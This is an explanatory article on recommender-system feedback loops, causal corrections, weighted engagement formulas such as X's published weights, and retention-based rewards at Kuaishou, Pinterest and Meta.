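Gupta and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified model. Papers belong to categories of equal size, and each round the system recommends one paper to every author. An author cites a recommended paper from a given category with probability *q*, which is the chance of noticing it multiplied by the chance of citing it once noticed. The system then sets each category's share of the next round's recommendations in proportion to the citations it received.

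The count for a category is proportional to its current share multiplied by *q*. The ratio between two categories' shares therefore grows by the factor *c* = *q₁*/*q₂* every round. If the two start out equal, then after *t* rounds the favoured category's share is

*c*ᵗ / (1 + *c*ᵗ)

This result holds for very large categories. In smaller ones, chance can reverse the outcome of a round, but Gupta and colleagues show that the probability of this shrinks exponentially as the categories grow.

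In the citation example, *q* is 0.72 for machine learning and 0.48 for physics, so *c* is 1.5. Machine learning's share of the recommendations rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 88% after five and 98% after ten. Physics falls to 2%, even though authors are as likely to cite a physics paper they notice as a machine learning paper they notice.

The loop depends on the system dividing citations by the total number of papers, which counts a paper it never recommended as one that the author rejected. If it divided by the number of recommendations instead, the estimates would stay at 0.72 and 0.48 and the shares would settle at 60% and 40%. If it also corrected for how often recommendations are noticed, *c* would be the ratio of the two appeals, 0.8 to 0.8, and the split would stay equal.

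Even after Gupta and colleagues' correction, real differences in appeal compound in the model. If two categories had appeals of 0.8 and 0.7, the more appealing one would have about 94% of the recommendations after 20 rounds. The correction means that the more appealing category leads, but it doesn't justify so large a lead.

A field experiment on the social network Bluesky is comparing ranking by interaction counts with ranking by interaction rates. According to the AEA RCT Registry, which publishes plans for randomized trials in economics, the researchers assign about 9,000 users of a trending news feed to nine separate "worlds". Three worlds rank posts mainly by their number of interactions, and the other six rank them by interactions per impression. Each world keeps its own counts, so if a post becomes popular in one world but not in another with the same rule, the difference is due to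 luck.

Rates can mislead, because a post with one impression and one like scores 100%. The researchers smooth the rates towards the average. In their measure of post quality, for example, they add 10 impressions at the average rate to every post. If the average were 2%, the post with one like would score about 11%. They expect that designs that spread attention more widely may also make it harder to predict which posts succeed. The trial runs until March 2027.

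### A causal remedy

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives an example of how a feedback loop can hide differences between users. One user likes drama and horror, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system shows both of them a drama, and both rate it highly. The system keeps showing them dramas, which they keep rating highly, so it never learns that their tastes differ.

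Ordinary training estimates how users rate the items that the system chooses for them. Krauth and colleagues instead estimate how users would rate an item if someone assigned it to them regardless of their history. In their model, past ratings affect the next recommendation only through the system's current estimates of each user's tastes. They can therefore remove the feedback loop's influence by weighting each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system, given those estimates, would recommend the item. This probability is known because the system sets it.

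Positivity is still a problem because many services never recommend the same film to a user twice, so its propensity drops to zero after the first showing. The CAFL algorithm fills these gaps with data from rounds when the propensity was above zero. This works only if the user's response to an item stays the same over time, so it would fail if recommendations change people's tastes. It also requires that each user had some chance of seeing each item at some point.

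Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL only in simulations. In one benchmark it cut the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. In most of their other tests, a model trained on data from items shown at random did better than CAFL. CAFL also made users' recommendations less alike in one simulated environment but more alike in another, where the feedback loop had not caused the similarity.

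### Does exposure create demand?

All these corrections are based on the assumption that showing people an item reveals its appeal but doesn't change it. But a recommendation might itself make people more likely to choose an item, and two studies from Netflix measure parts of this effect.

Zielnicki and colleagues fitted a model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US Netflix users. In the model, a title's attraction is the sum of its match with the user's tastes, a bonus if Netflix recommends it, and a random term. They used the random exploration already built into the recommendations to separate the bonus from taste. They then checked the model against an experiment that raised or lowered the prominence of different kinds of title. Its predictions of how viewing would shift between titles correlated with the actual shifts at 0.86.

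Recommending a title to an average user roughly tripled the chance that they would watch it. However, Netflix doesn't recommend titles to average users. The researchers compared users who got a recommendation for a title with average users who didn't, and divided the difference in viewing into three parts:

| Source of the difference | Share |
|---|---|
| Selection: these users were more likely to watch the title anyway | 51.3% |
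| Exposure: the effect a recommendation has on an average user | 6.8% |
| Targeting: the extra effect it has on the users Netflix picks | 41.9% |

Exposure can triple the chance that someone watches a title, but it explains only 6.8% of the difference in viewing between recommended and other titles because that difference is so large. About half of the difference would exist without any recommendation, so attributing every play of a recommended title to the recommender would greatly overstate its influence.

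*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers that ran for 60 days between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommender system as it was at the start, while the treatment group got every improvement Netflix released during the period. Both groups saw recommendations throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of better recommendations, not of exposure itself.

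| Outcome | Change with the updated system |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Share of plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |
| Titles watched for at least 30 minutes, or to the end if shorter | +1.3% |
| Thumbs-up ratings | +0.57% |

The updated system moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones, and viewing shifted the same way. An index of concentration, which rises when a few titles account for most of the total, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

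Aridor and colleagues explain these results with a model like the earlier one. A user's enjoyment of title *j* is *Uⱼ*, but the user chooses according to

*Vⱼ* = *Uⱼ* + *b* if the system recommends *j*, and *Vⱼ* = *Uⱼ* if it does not

where *b* is a positive bonus. The user picks the title with the highest *V*, or watches nothing if every *V* is below zero. Suppose *b* is 0.5. A user with *U* = 0.4 for a comedy and *U* = 0.1 for a thriller picks the comedy if left alone, but picks the thriller if Netflix recommends it, since 0.6 is more than 0.4. A documentary with *U* = −0.3 also gets a play if it is the recommended title and nothing else appeals, although the user would have chosen to watch nothing without the recommendation.

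In this model, a play shows that *V* was high but is weaker evidence that *U* was high. The bonus stands for the search effort a recommendation saves the user, which can be a real benefit, but it could equally stand for the pull of a large picture at the top of the screen. Both would produce the same plays. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about users' welfare for a similar reason.

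In the experiment, users found more titles that they watched for at least 30 minutes or rated highly, but these titles made up a slightly smaller share of everything they played. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were of marginal titles users would otherwise have skipped. When the researchers tried to adjust for this, they could not tell whether the newly played titles suited users better or worse than the ones they replaced.

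The results show that recommendations can raise total viewing as well as redistribute it. They don't show that recommendations gave anyone a new taste, because helping people find films they already wanted would also raise viewing. Aridor and colleagues assume that the bonus stayed constant over the 60 days and did not measure changes in taste.

### What remains after a perfect correction

Even with exact propensities and unlimited data, a team would learn only how likely each user is to click on each item they notice. The sensational clip would still rank above the tutorial, although far fewer of the clip's viewers say it was worth their time.

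Joachims and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the weighted method still finds the best ranking when users sometimes click on irrelevant results, as long as they click on relevant ones more often. In their simulations, the method kept its advantage even when about 60% of clicks went to irrelevant results. But the proof assumes that all irrelevant results attract mistaken clicks at the same rate. Clickbait violates this assumption, so correcting for position could rank it first with more confidence. To rank the tutorial above the clip, the system needs evidence of what happened after the click.

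## Engagement as a weighted sum of predicted actions

Large feeds get evidence of what happened after the click from the other things users do. Someone who opens a video may watch it to the end, reply, send it to a friend or ask to see fewer like it. The ranking score is a weighted sum of predictions of these actions:

score(*h*, *a*) = Σ*ᵢ* *wᵢ* × P(action *i* | history *h*, item *a* shown)

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of action *i*, which is positive for actions the platform wants more of and negative for actions it wants fewer of. Ranking by expected clicks is the special case where clicks have a weight of 1 and all other actions 0. For amounts such as viewing time, the expected number of seconds or minutes replaces the probability.

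Here are two such scores for the three videos. The first is the expected minutes watched, which is the click probability multiplied by the minutes watched per click. The second is the click probability plus ten times the reply probability.

| Video | Expected minutes | Click + 10 × reply |
|---|---|---|
| A: sensational clip | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| B: tutorial | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| C: friend's video | 0.40 | 1.00 |

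The tutorial comes first on minutes and last on the second score, which the friend's video wins.

### What a weight means

The weights set how much each predicted action counts relative to the others. In the second score, one extra percentage point of reply probability counts as much as ten extra points of click probability. If the reply weight is *w*, the clip scores 0.30 + 0.05*w* and the friend's video scores 0.20 + 0.08*w*, so the friend's video ranks above the clip only when *w* is above about 3.3. The tutorial can't rank first at any positive *w*, because the clip has higher predicted probabilities of both clicks and replies. To put the tutorial first, the score needs a term for something the tutorial does well, such as holding viewers for six minutes.

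Only the ratios between weights affect how items are ranked, since doubling all the weights doubles every score. The sum also gives each action the same value whatever else the user does, so a reply adds the same amount whether the user watched the whole video or closed it after two seconds.

### X's published formula

X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case. It published code for its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). That release showed which actions counted for or against a post but not how much each one counted, as heise online pointed out in *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

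X's documentation, updated in May (X, 2026), lists fifteen predictions. Eleven are for actions such as liking, replying, reposting, quoting, opening the post, viewing a video and following the author. The other four are for choosing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. A single model based on xAI's Grok computes all the probabilities from the user's past engagement. It scores each post independently of the other candidates.

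On August 13, 2026, X released the numerical weights too. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Following an external link | 0.2 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
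| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Dwell is the time a user spends on a post before scrolling on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, finds two terms for it. The prediction of whether the user will dwell at all has a weight of 0, and each predicted second has a weight of 0.004. A post predicted to hold a user for ten seconds therefore gets 0.04, as much as it would get from an 8% chance of a like.

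Suppose we scored the three videos with X's weights, counting a click as opening the post and measuring viewing time in raw seconds. The friend's video would score 0.58, the clip 0.44 and the tutorial 0.27. Replies alone would account for 0.40 of the friend's 0.58 and 0.25 of the clip's 0.44. The tutorial has the longest expected viewing time, but its 43 seconds would add only 0.17 to its score.

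X adds 15 to the reply weight of 5, for a total of 20, if the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one. The friend's video would then score 1.78, four times as much as the clip.

X adjusts the scores after adding them up. It moves negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive total. It multiplies the score of a post that follows *k* others by the same author by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, so an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third keeps 43.75%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. X can also lift one little-seen post by a small author to around 15th or 16th place, as a form of exploration.

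The weights keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reports that the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 by early December 2026, and he presents this as a higher penalty. The penalty rose relative to copied links, whose weight stayed at 20, but fell relative to likes, whose weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. One "not interested" offset 86 likes in August and 79 in December.

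Viewing time may soon matter more. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). The December code also has a term for finishing a video, but its weight is 0.

Outsiders can't check that X's servers run the published code with the published settings, as several readers objected in comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Mick also found that the public files were missing at least one switch that affects the score.

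### Twitter's ten weights in 2023

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. The code itself left out the weights, but a readme file gave them, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* The score had ten terms, which Landian News set out in *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*:

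| Predicted action | Weight, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Opening the conversation and staying at least two minutes | 10 |
| Opening the conversation and liking or replying to a post | 11 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 |
| Replying | 13.5 |
| Replying, with the author then engaging with the reply | 75 |
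| Reacting negatively | −74 |
| Reporting | −369 |

Social Media Today explained that "reacting negatively" covered tapping "show less often", muting and blocking. The 2026 formula gives these actions separate weights. A reply counted as much as 27 likes in 2023 and 10 in August 2026, or 40 if it was on an original post and the viewer and author followed each other.

The 2023 formula had no prediction for pausing on a post while scrolling. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed this, arguing that people can't help staring at trashy content they would never choose to share. Two of the formula's ten terms did depend on how long someone watched or stayed, but only after the user played a video or opened a conversation. The 2026 dwell term rewards a post for holding the user's attention in the feed, which is the practice the institute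 warned about.

### How companies set the weights

A weight partly reflects how common the action is. According to Twitter's 2023 documentation, engineers originally chose the weights so that each term contributed about equally to the average score, which meant giving rare actions large weights. They then adjusted the weights from time to time to improve platform metrics.

This explains a mistake that spread after the August release. People divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X replied in the code that each weight multiplies the probability that this viewer will take the action, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If an average post has a 2% chance of a like, the like term adds 0.01 to its score. The report term subtracts less than 0.005 on average, which offsets less than half of the like term.

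From this starting point, a team can compare weights in an A/B test. In the running example, it might test a reply weight of 3, which puts the clip ahead by 0.45 to 0.44, against a weight of 10, which puts the friend's video ahead. But engineers have to choose a few combinations to test, because there are too many to try them all. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in X's August code, and even two possible weights for each would give 2⁶⁰ versions, or about a billion billion.

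Choosing which metric decides the test is also a matter of judgement, as is deciding whether any result is unacceptable regardless of that metric. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube's engineers tuned their weights by hand to balance engagement against satisfaction. Their score multiplied the weighted predictions instead of adding them, which makes it harder for one very high prediction to make up for a very low one.

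### Watch time at YouTube

YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) explains how it estimated expected watch time with logistic regression, a method designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression normally learns the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without one. YouTube weighted the training examples so that an impression without a click counted once and an impression with a click counted in proportion to the time watched.

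With *N* impressions, *k* clicks and a watch time of *Tᵢ* for each click, the model then learns

odds = Σ*ᵢ* *Tᵢ* / (*N* − *k*) = E[*T*] / (1 − *P*)

where E[*T*] is the average watch time per impression and *P* is the click rate. When few impressions lead to clicks, 1 − *P* is close to 1 and the odds are close to the expected watch time.

For the tutorial, 100 impressions bring 12 clicks of 6 minutes each. The odds are therefore 72 minutes watched divided by 88 impressions without a click, or 0.82, compared with a true average of 0.72 minutes per impression. The friend's video gets 0.50 instead of 0.40, and the clip gets 0.43 instead of 0.30. The method overestimates items with high click rates the most, but the order here is still correct.

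Watch time counts every minute equally, whether the viewer is bored or absorbed, and a short video can't add more watch time than its own length. YouTube has since added other predictions, including how users would answer surveys. It names clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes among its signals but doesn't publish their weights.

### TikTok's reported formula

TikTok's formula became public through a leak. Smith (2021), in the *New York Times* article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, reported on an internal document that gave a simplified version:

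score = P(like) × *V*(like) + P(comment) × *V*(comment) + E(playtime) × *V*(playtime) + P(play) × *V*(play)

Each *V* is a weight, so this is also a weighted sum, with expected viewing time as one of its terms. According to the document, which gave no values for the weights, the real equation was more complicated. TikTok has not published its current formula or weights.

### Facebook's interaction weights

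In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported the points Facebook assigned to each type of interaction in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or message was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points with multipliers based on how the two people were connected.

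One of the emoji reactions was an angry face, which could add five times as much to a post's score as a like. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages until it reached zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were no less active. Predicted angry reactions now count against a post, though Meta has not published the current weights.

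### Angry replies

Facebook could change the weight of angry reactions because users had a separate button for them. Replies are not labeled by emotion, so the predicted probability of a reply covers both grateful and angry replies, and both get the same weight.

If the sensational clip starts a quarrel, its reply probability might rise from 0.05 to 0.08. With a reply weight of 10, that raises its score from 0.80 to 1.10, above the friend's video at 1.00, even if every extra reply is a complaint.

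Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found signs of this on X in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, but posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), users engaged with posts that went against their values by replying, though replies made up only 6.8% of interactions.

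The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. Also, not all replies to opponents are angry or regretted, and Epstein told 404 Media that many people probably do want to engage with them. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed the mechanism in response to the study. He wrote that the reply predictor had contributed more than anything else to users seeing ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and that X knew that replying angrily led people to see more of it.

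### Can "not interested" correct for this?

One argument for the weighted sum is that it can include negative terms. A user who hates a post can choose "not interested" or mute the author, and the large negative weights on these actions should push similar posts down. The Knight First Amendment Institute praised Twitter's 2023 formula because it let users improve their feeds by taking a little time to teach the system what they didn't want.

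The negative weights are large enough to change the ranking if people use the buttons. In August, one "not interested" on X offset 8.64 replies, so its weight in the running example would be about −86. The quarrelsome clip leads the friend's video by 0.10. It would fall behind again if its chance of getting a "not interested" exceeded the friend's video's by more than 0.10 ÷ 86, or about 0.12 percentage points. That is one extra "not interested" for every 26 extra replies.

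But users rarely send these signals. X has given a rate only for reports, relative to likes. The 2023 weights allow a rough guess about the rest. If each term still contributed equally when Twitter published them, negative reactions were about 148 times rarer than likes. If users liked 3% of impressions, they would have reacted negatively to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The clip would need nearly seven times that rate to lose its lead. A post that disgusts people might reach it, but one that people enjoy arguing with probably wouldn't, because its high ranking comes from users who chose to reply.

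Rarity also makes the predictions less reliable. Estimating a 5% reply rate with a standard error of a fifth of that rate takes about 500 impressions. For an event that happens once in 5,000 impressions, the same relative precision takes about 125,000. A large weight then magnifies any error. With X's August weights, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a report changes the score as much as an error of 47 percentage points in the chance of a like.

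A platform has enough impressions to estimate rare events across millions of users, but hardly any individual presses "not interested" often enough for the model to learn much from it, so the model has to rely on data from people with similar habits. According to Antipov, X explains in code comments that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to users who behave similarly. If someone argues a lot but never presses "not interested", the prediction for that person depends largely on whether other people who argue a lot press it.

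Pressing the button may also have little effect. In Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) analysed data from more than 20,000 YouTube users and estimated that "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%.

X has since changed the reply term. Bier wrote, without publishing data, that X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" on friends' posts and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code instead adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Mick reports that X also labels posts that fish for replies and stops counting their predicted replies, although it isn't clear from the public code whether this is switched on.

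The boost for friends uses the relationship between two people as a proxy for the tone of the reply. A quarrel between friends therefore gets a weight of 20, more than the 5 given to a grateful reply to a stranger.

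## Return visits and long-term value as the reward

A weighted sum of predicted actions scores a post by what the user is likely to do with it now. If a quarrelsome feed gets more replies this week but drives people away next month, the score counts the replies and misses the loss. To capture both, the reward has to cover many visits:

*V*(π) = E[ *r₀* + γ*r₁* + γ²*r₂* + … ] = E[ Σ*ₜ* γᵗ*rₜ* ]

Here *rₜ* is the reward from visit *t*, such as the number of clicks, and it is 0 if the user has stopped coming. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later visits. With γ at 0, only the current visit matters. With γ at 0.9, a click ten visits from now counts about a third as much as a click in the current visit.

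Suppose a system shows a user the same kind of item on every visit. Each visit produces *c* clicks, after which the user either comes back, with probability *p*, or leaves for good. Without discounting (γ = 1), the expected total is

*c* + *pc* + *p*²*c* + … = *c* / (1 − *p*)

| Item | Clicks per visit | Chance of return | Expected clicks in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational | 1.0 | 50% | 2 |
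| Useful | 0.6 | 80% | 3 |
| Habit-forming | 0.6 | 90% | 6 |

The sensational item gets the most clicks per visit, but the useful item has a higher total once return visits are counted. The habit-forming item has a higher total than both, even if users regret every visit, because regret lowers the total only if it makes people click less or stay away.

Changing the discount factor γ never makes the useful item rank first, because the habit-forming item gets just as many clicks and brings more people back. With discounting, the total is *c* / (1 − γ*p*), which ranks the sensational item first when γ is below 2/3 and the habit-forming item first when γ is above 2/3.

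### Why returns are hard to learn from

A return comes hours or days after a recommendation, much later than a click, and by then the system may be using a different policy. Returns also depend on many things besides recommendations, such as social events, the day of the week and how active the user already was (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*).

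This noise hides small improvements. Suppose 60% of users normally return the next day and a new policy raises this to 60.1%. An A/B test would need about 1.9 million users in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Even when recommendations bring a user back, the log doesn't show which ones did. If a user watches 100 videos and returns the next day, the system has to divide the credit for that one return among all 100 videos.

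### Learning from return times at Kuaishou

One remedy is reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning a policy by trial and error when rewards depend on a whole sequence of choices. Kuaishou's system, RLUR, uses it to set the weights in the ranking score. On each request, the policy sets a weight between 0 and 4 for each of eight predictions, including watch time, likes and comments, so a predicted like can count for more with one user than with another. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums.

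The policy learns to make return times short. If *Tᵢ* is the time between the last request of visit *i* and the first request of the next visit, it minimizes

*T₁* + γ*T₂* + γ²*T₃* + …

with γ at 0.95. The discount applies only between visits. If it applied to every request, then from the first request of a 50-request visit, the coming return time would count for only 8% of its real length.

A model called a critic estimates this sum at each request. During a visit, training moves each estimate towards the one at the next request. At the last request, the target is the actual return time plus 0.95 times the estimate for the following visit. Over many visits, the estimates at earlier requests come to reflect how soon users return.

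To reduce the noise, Cai and colleagues divide each return time by a lower bound on that user's expected return time. To calculate the bound, they take a threshold that 60% of return times fall below and use a second model to estimate the chance that the user will return sooner than that. They then multiply the threshold by the chance of a later return.

Suppose the threshold is 20 hours. A regular user with a 75% chance of returning within that time has a predicted return time of 0.25 × 20 = 5 hours, and an occasional user with a 25% chance has a predicted return time of 15 hours. If both return after 10 hours, the regular user scores 2.0 and the occasional user 0.67. Lower is better, so the same 10 hours is a poor result for the regular user and a good one for the occasional user. RLUR also trains separate policies for highly active and less active users, so the highly active users don't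 dominate the learning.

RLUR rewards watch time and interactions during the visit as well as return visits, because the researchers found it inefficient to learn only from a signal that arrives after the visit ends.

In a live test, Kuaishou compared RLUR with an automated search for good ranking weights. The gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100, which the paper doesn't explain. By then, RLUR users were opening the app 0.45% more often. Daily active users were up 0.2%, next-day retention 0.053% and seven-day retention 0.063%. These gains are small but, according to Cai and colleagues, well above what counts as significant on short-video platforms. The test didn't measure whether users were glad to open the app more often, and a stronger habit would produce the same results.

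### Early stand-ins for retention at Pinterest

Another remedy is to find behaviour during a visit that predicts later returns, and reward that instead. Bakhshi and colleagues describe how Meta has tried using survey answers about intent to return. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) look for predictive behaviour on Pinterest, where people browse and save images called Pins.

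The researchers began with users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model to predict which users would do so from a single day's behaviour. Given one user who became active and one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

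Some signals that seemed to predict later activity measured only how much people had scrolled. Clicks on Pins had a positive relationship with later activity at first, but it became negative once the researchers divided clicks by impressions and compared the result with the user's own usual rate. The relationship remained positive for saving Pins and exploring related Pins. The team used these results to build three kinds of reward.

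**Deeper sessions.** After a user opens a recommended Pin, the system adds up the valuable actions that follow in the same session:

*R* = Σ*ᵢ* γ*ⁱ*⁻¹ × *w*(action at step *i*)

The weight *w* is positive for actions such as saves, downloads and screenshots, and zero for the rest. If γ were 0.5 and each of these actions had a weight of 1, the original Pin would get a credit of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for a save at the first step and a download at the third.

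The system subtracts a penalty from the reward when someone opens a Pin, leaves within 1 second (half a second for non-core users) and does nothing valuable afterwards.

The use-case adoption reward is 1 if the user engages with a Pin unlike all of their established interests, and 0 otherwise. The system represents each interest and Pin as a list of numbers, and counts a Pin as new if its similarity to every interest is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.6 worked best.

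Pinterest can add predictions of these rewards to the weighted sum that makes up its ranking score. It chooses weights that keep immediate engagement steady while raising measures related to retention. For use-case adoption, it instead doubled the weight of the relevant examples in training.

The team tested each reward on Pinterest's home feed for three to four weeks. A "successful session" is one in which the user takes at least one action, such as saving a Pin, opening one or searching.

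| Measure | Deeper sessions | Negative rewards | Use-case adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful sessions, core users | +0.24% | +0.16% | +0.10% |
| Successful sessions, other users | +0.48% | +0.16% | +0.10% |
| Time spent, core users | +0.09% | +0.46% | +0.16% |
| Time spent, other users | +0.10% | +0.24% | +0.11% |

Whether a session counts as successful depends partly on the actions the system now rewards, so the number of people who visit is better evidence of retention. Weekly active users rose by 0.1% when the deeper-session reward counted saves, and by about 0.11% when Pinterest extended that reward to notifications.

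When the negative reward first launched, it was a poor stand-in for some users' interest. It used a one-second threshold for everyone, and overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period retention and engagement fell among non-core users. Their chance of taking a valuable action rises sharply after about half a second, so the one-second rule was penalizing some Pins that interested them. Separate thresholds for core and non-core users fixed the problem.

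The argument for rewarding deeper sessions is also limited because it relies on observational evidence, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Users return sooner after longer sessions, with a median difference of about 2.2 hours between sessions above and below five minutes. But keen users may both stay longer and return sooner, so lengthening someone's session might not bring them back any earlier.

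### Cunningham's case that retention is the real goal

If platforms want people to return, why do they rank posts by clicks and replies? Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, argues that engagement is mostly a means to retention. Cunningham wrote the essay for the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety. The argument runs as follows:

1. Platform leaders care most about long-run retention, usually measured by daily active users, and would give up a good deal of engagement to raise it.
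2. Ranking by predicted engagement raises retention compared with showing the newest posts first.
3. Platforms therefore rank mainly by engagement.
4. Low-quality posts often get high engagement but reduce retention.
5. Platforms therefore add measures of quality to the ranking score.

To support the first step, Cunningham points out that companies give their number of active users in quarterly reports and knows of none that publishes total engagement. This is less clear-cut because Meta has told investors about rising time spent. As an exception, Cunningham allows that a company may accept slightly lower retention in a test if engagement rises, because one person's likes and comments make the platform more attractive to others.

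For the second step, Cunningham estimates that ranking by engagement raises daily active users by 1% to 9% and time spent by 10% to 99% over the long term. The essay cites Facebook and Instagram experiments whose reported results include time spent but not daily active users, so the retention estimate is harder to check.

The fourth step seems paradoxical because engagement and quality each correlate positively with retention but have zero or negative correlation with each other. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with beautiful, bland apples. Looks and taste can both bring customers back even if the best-looking apples aren't the tastiest.

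The essay gives a formula for combining the two. If *e* is a post's predicted engagement and *q* its predicted quality, both in standard deviations from the average, then its expected effect on retention is

E[*retention effect* | *e*, *q*] = [(*a* − *cb*)*e* + (*b* − *ca*)*q*] / (1 − *c*²)

where *a* is the correlation of engagement with the retention effect, *b* is the correlation of quality with it, and *c* is the correlation between engagement and quality. This assumes that all three follow a joint normal distribution.

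If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is −0.2, the formula becomes roughly 0.48*e* + 0.40*q*. A misleading post with *e* = 2 and *q* = −2 scores 0.17, while a solid post with *e* = 1 and *q* = 1 scores 0.88. Ranking by engagement alone would put the misleading post first.

Cunningham's evidence on quality comes largely from Facebook. A leaked internal analysis from 2019 found that low-quality posts had significantly higher predicted engagement. But Cunningham notes that the ranking itself can produce this correlation. If Facebook already demotes low-quality posts, only the most engaging ones reach users, so the low-quality posts people see will be unusually engaging even if quality and engagement are unrelated across all posts.

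The evidence that quality helps retention comes from experiments. When Facebook demoted engagement bait, copied material and exaggerated headlines, it found that long-run retention rose in most cases. Cunningham says that YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time cut views at first but raised retention in the long run.

A recommender rewarded for retention may still show content that the platform might want to remove. Cunningham reports that showing less "sensitive" content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship, often lowers retention. Platforms reduce it anyway, partly from a sense of duty and partly because of advertisers, regulators and the press.

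### Inferring value from returns

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta propose using return visits to work out which items users value. They borrow a distinction from psychology between System 1, which is fast and impulsive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Behaviour within a visit mixes the two, since someone may keep scrolling on impulse. They assume that impulse brings people back only for a short time, while real usefulness, which they call utility, has a longer effect.

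Their model gives each user a rate of arrival at time *t*:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁ exp(−β₁(*t* − *t*′)) + α₂β₂ exp(−β₂(*t* − *t*′)) ]

The sum runs over past visits *t*′, and μ is the rate at which the user would arrive without them. The first term is the effect of impulse, and the second is the effect of utility. α₁ and α₂ are the numbers of further visits that impulse and utility, respectively, are expected to trigger directly, and they depend on which items the user saw. β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade. β₁ is assumed to be larger, so the effect of impulse fades faster.

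In most of the simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If time is measured in days, the impulsive pull falls to about 2% of its starting strength after one day, and the useful pull falls to 37%. Items that bring people back within hours but not days therefore look impulsive, while items with a longer effect look useful. The recommender ranks items by their estimated utility.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data can separate the pull of impulse from the pull of utility if the two fade at different speeds, the items vary enough, and what users see doesn't depend on the timing of their earlier visits. Real feeds break the last condition because they use each visit to choose what to show next. In simulations, the method achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by a mixture of both pulls lost almost half of that utility when the two conflicted even slightly.

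The researchers generated all the data from their own model, so the tests show that the method works if the model is right. The method also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users.

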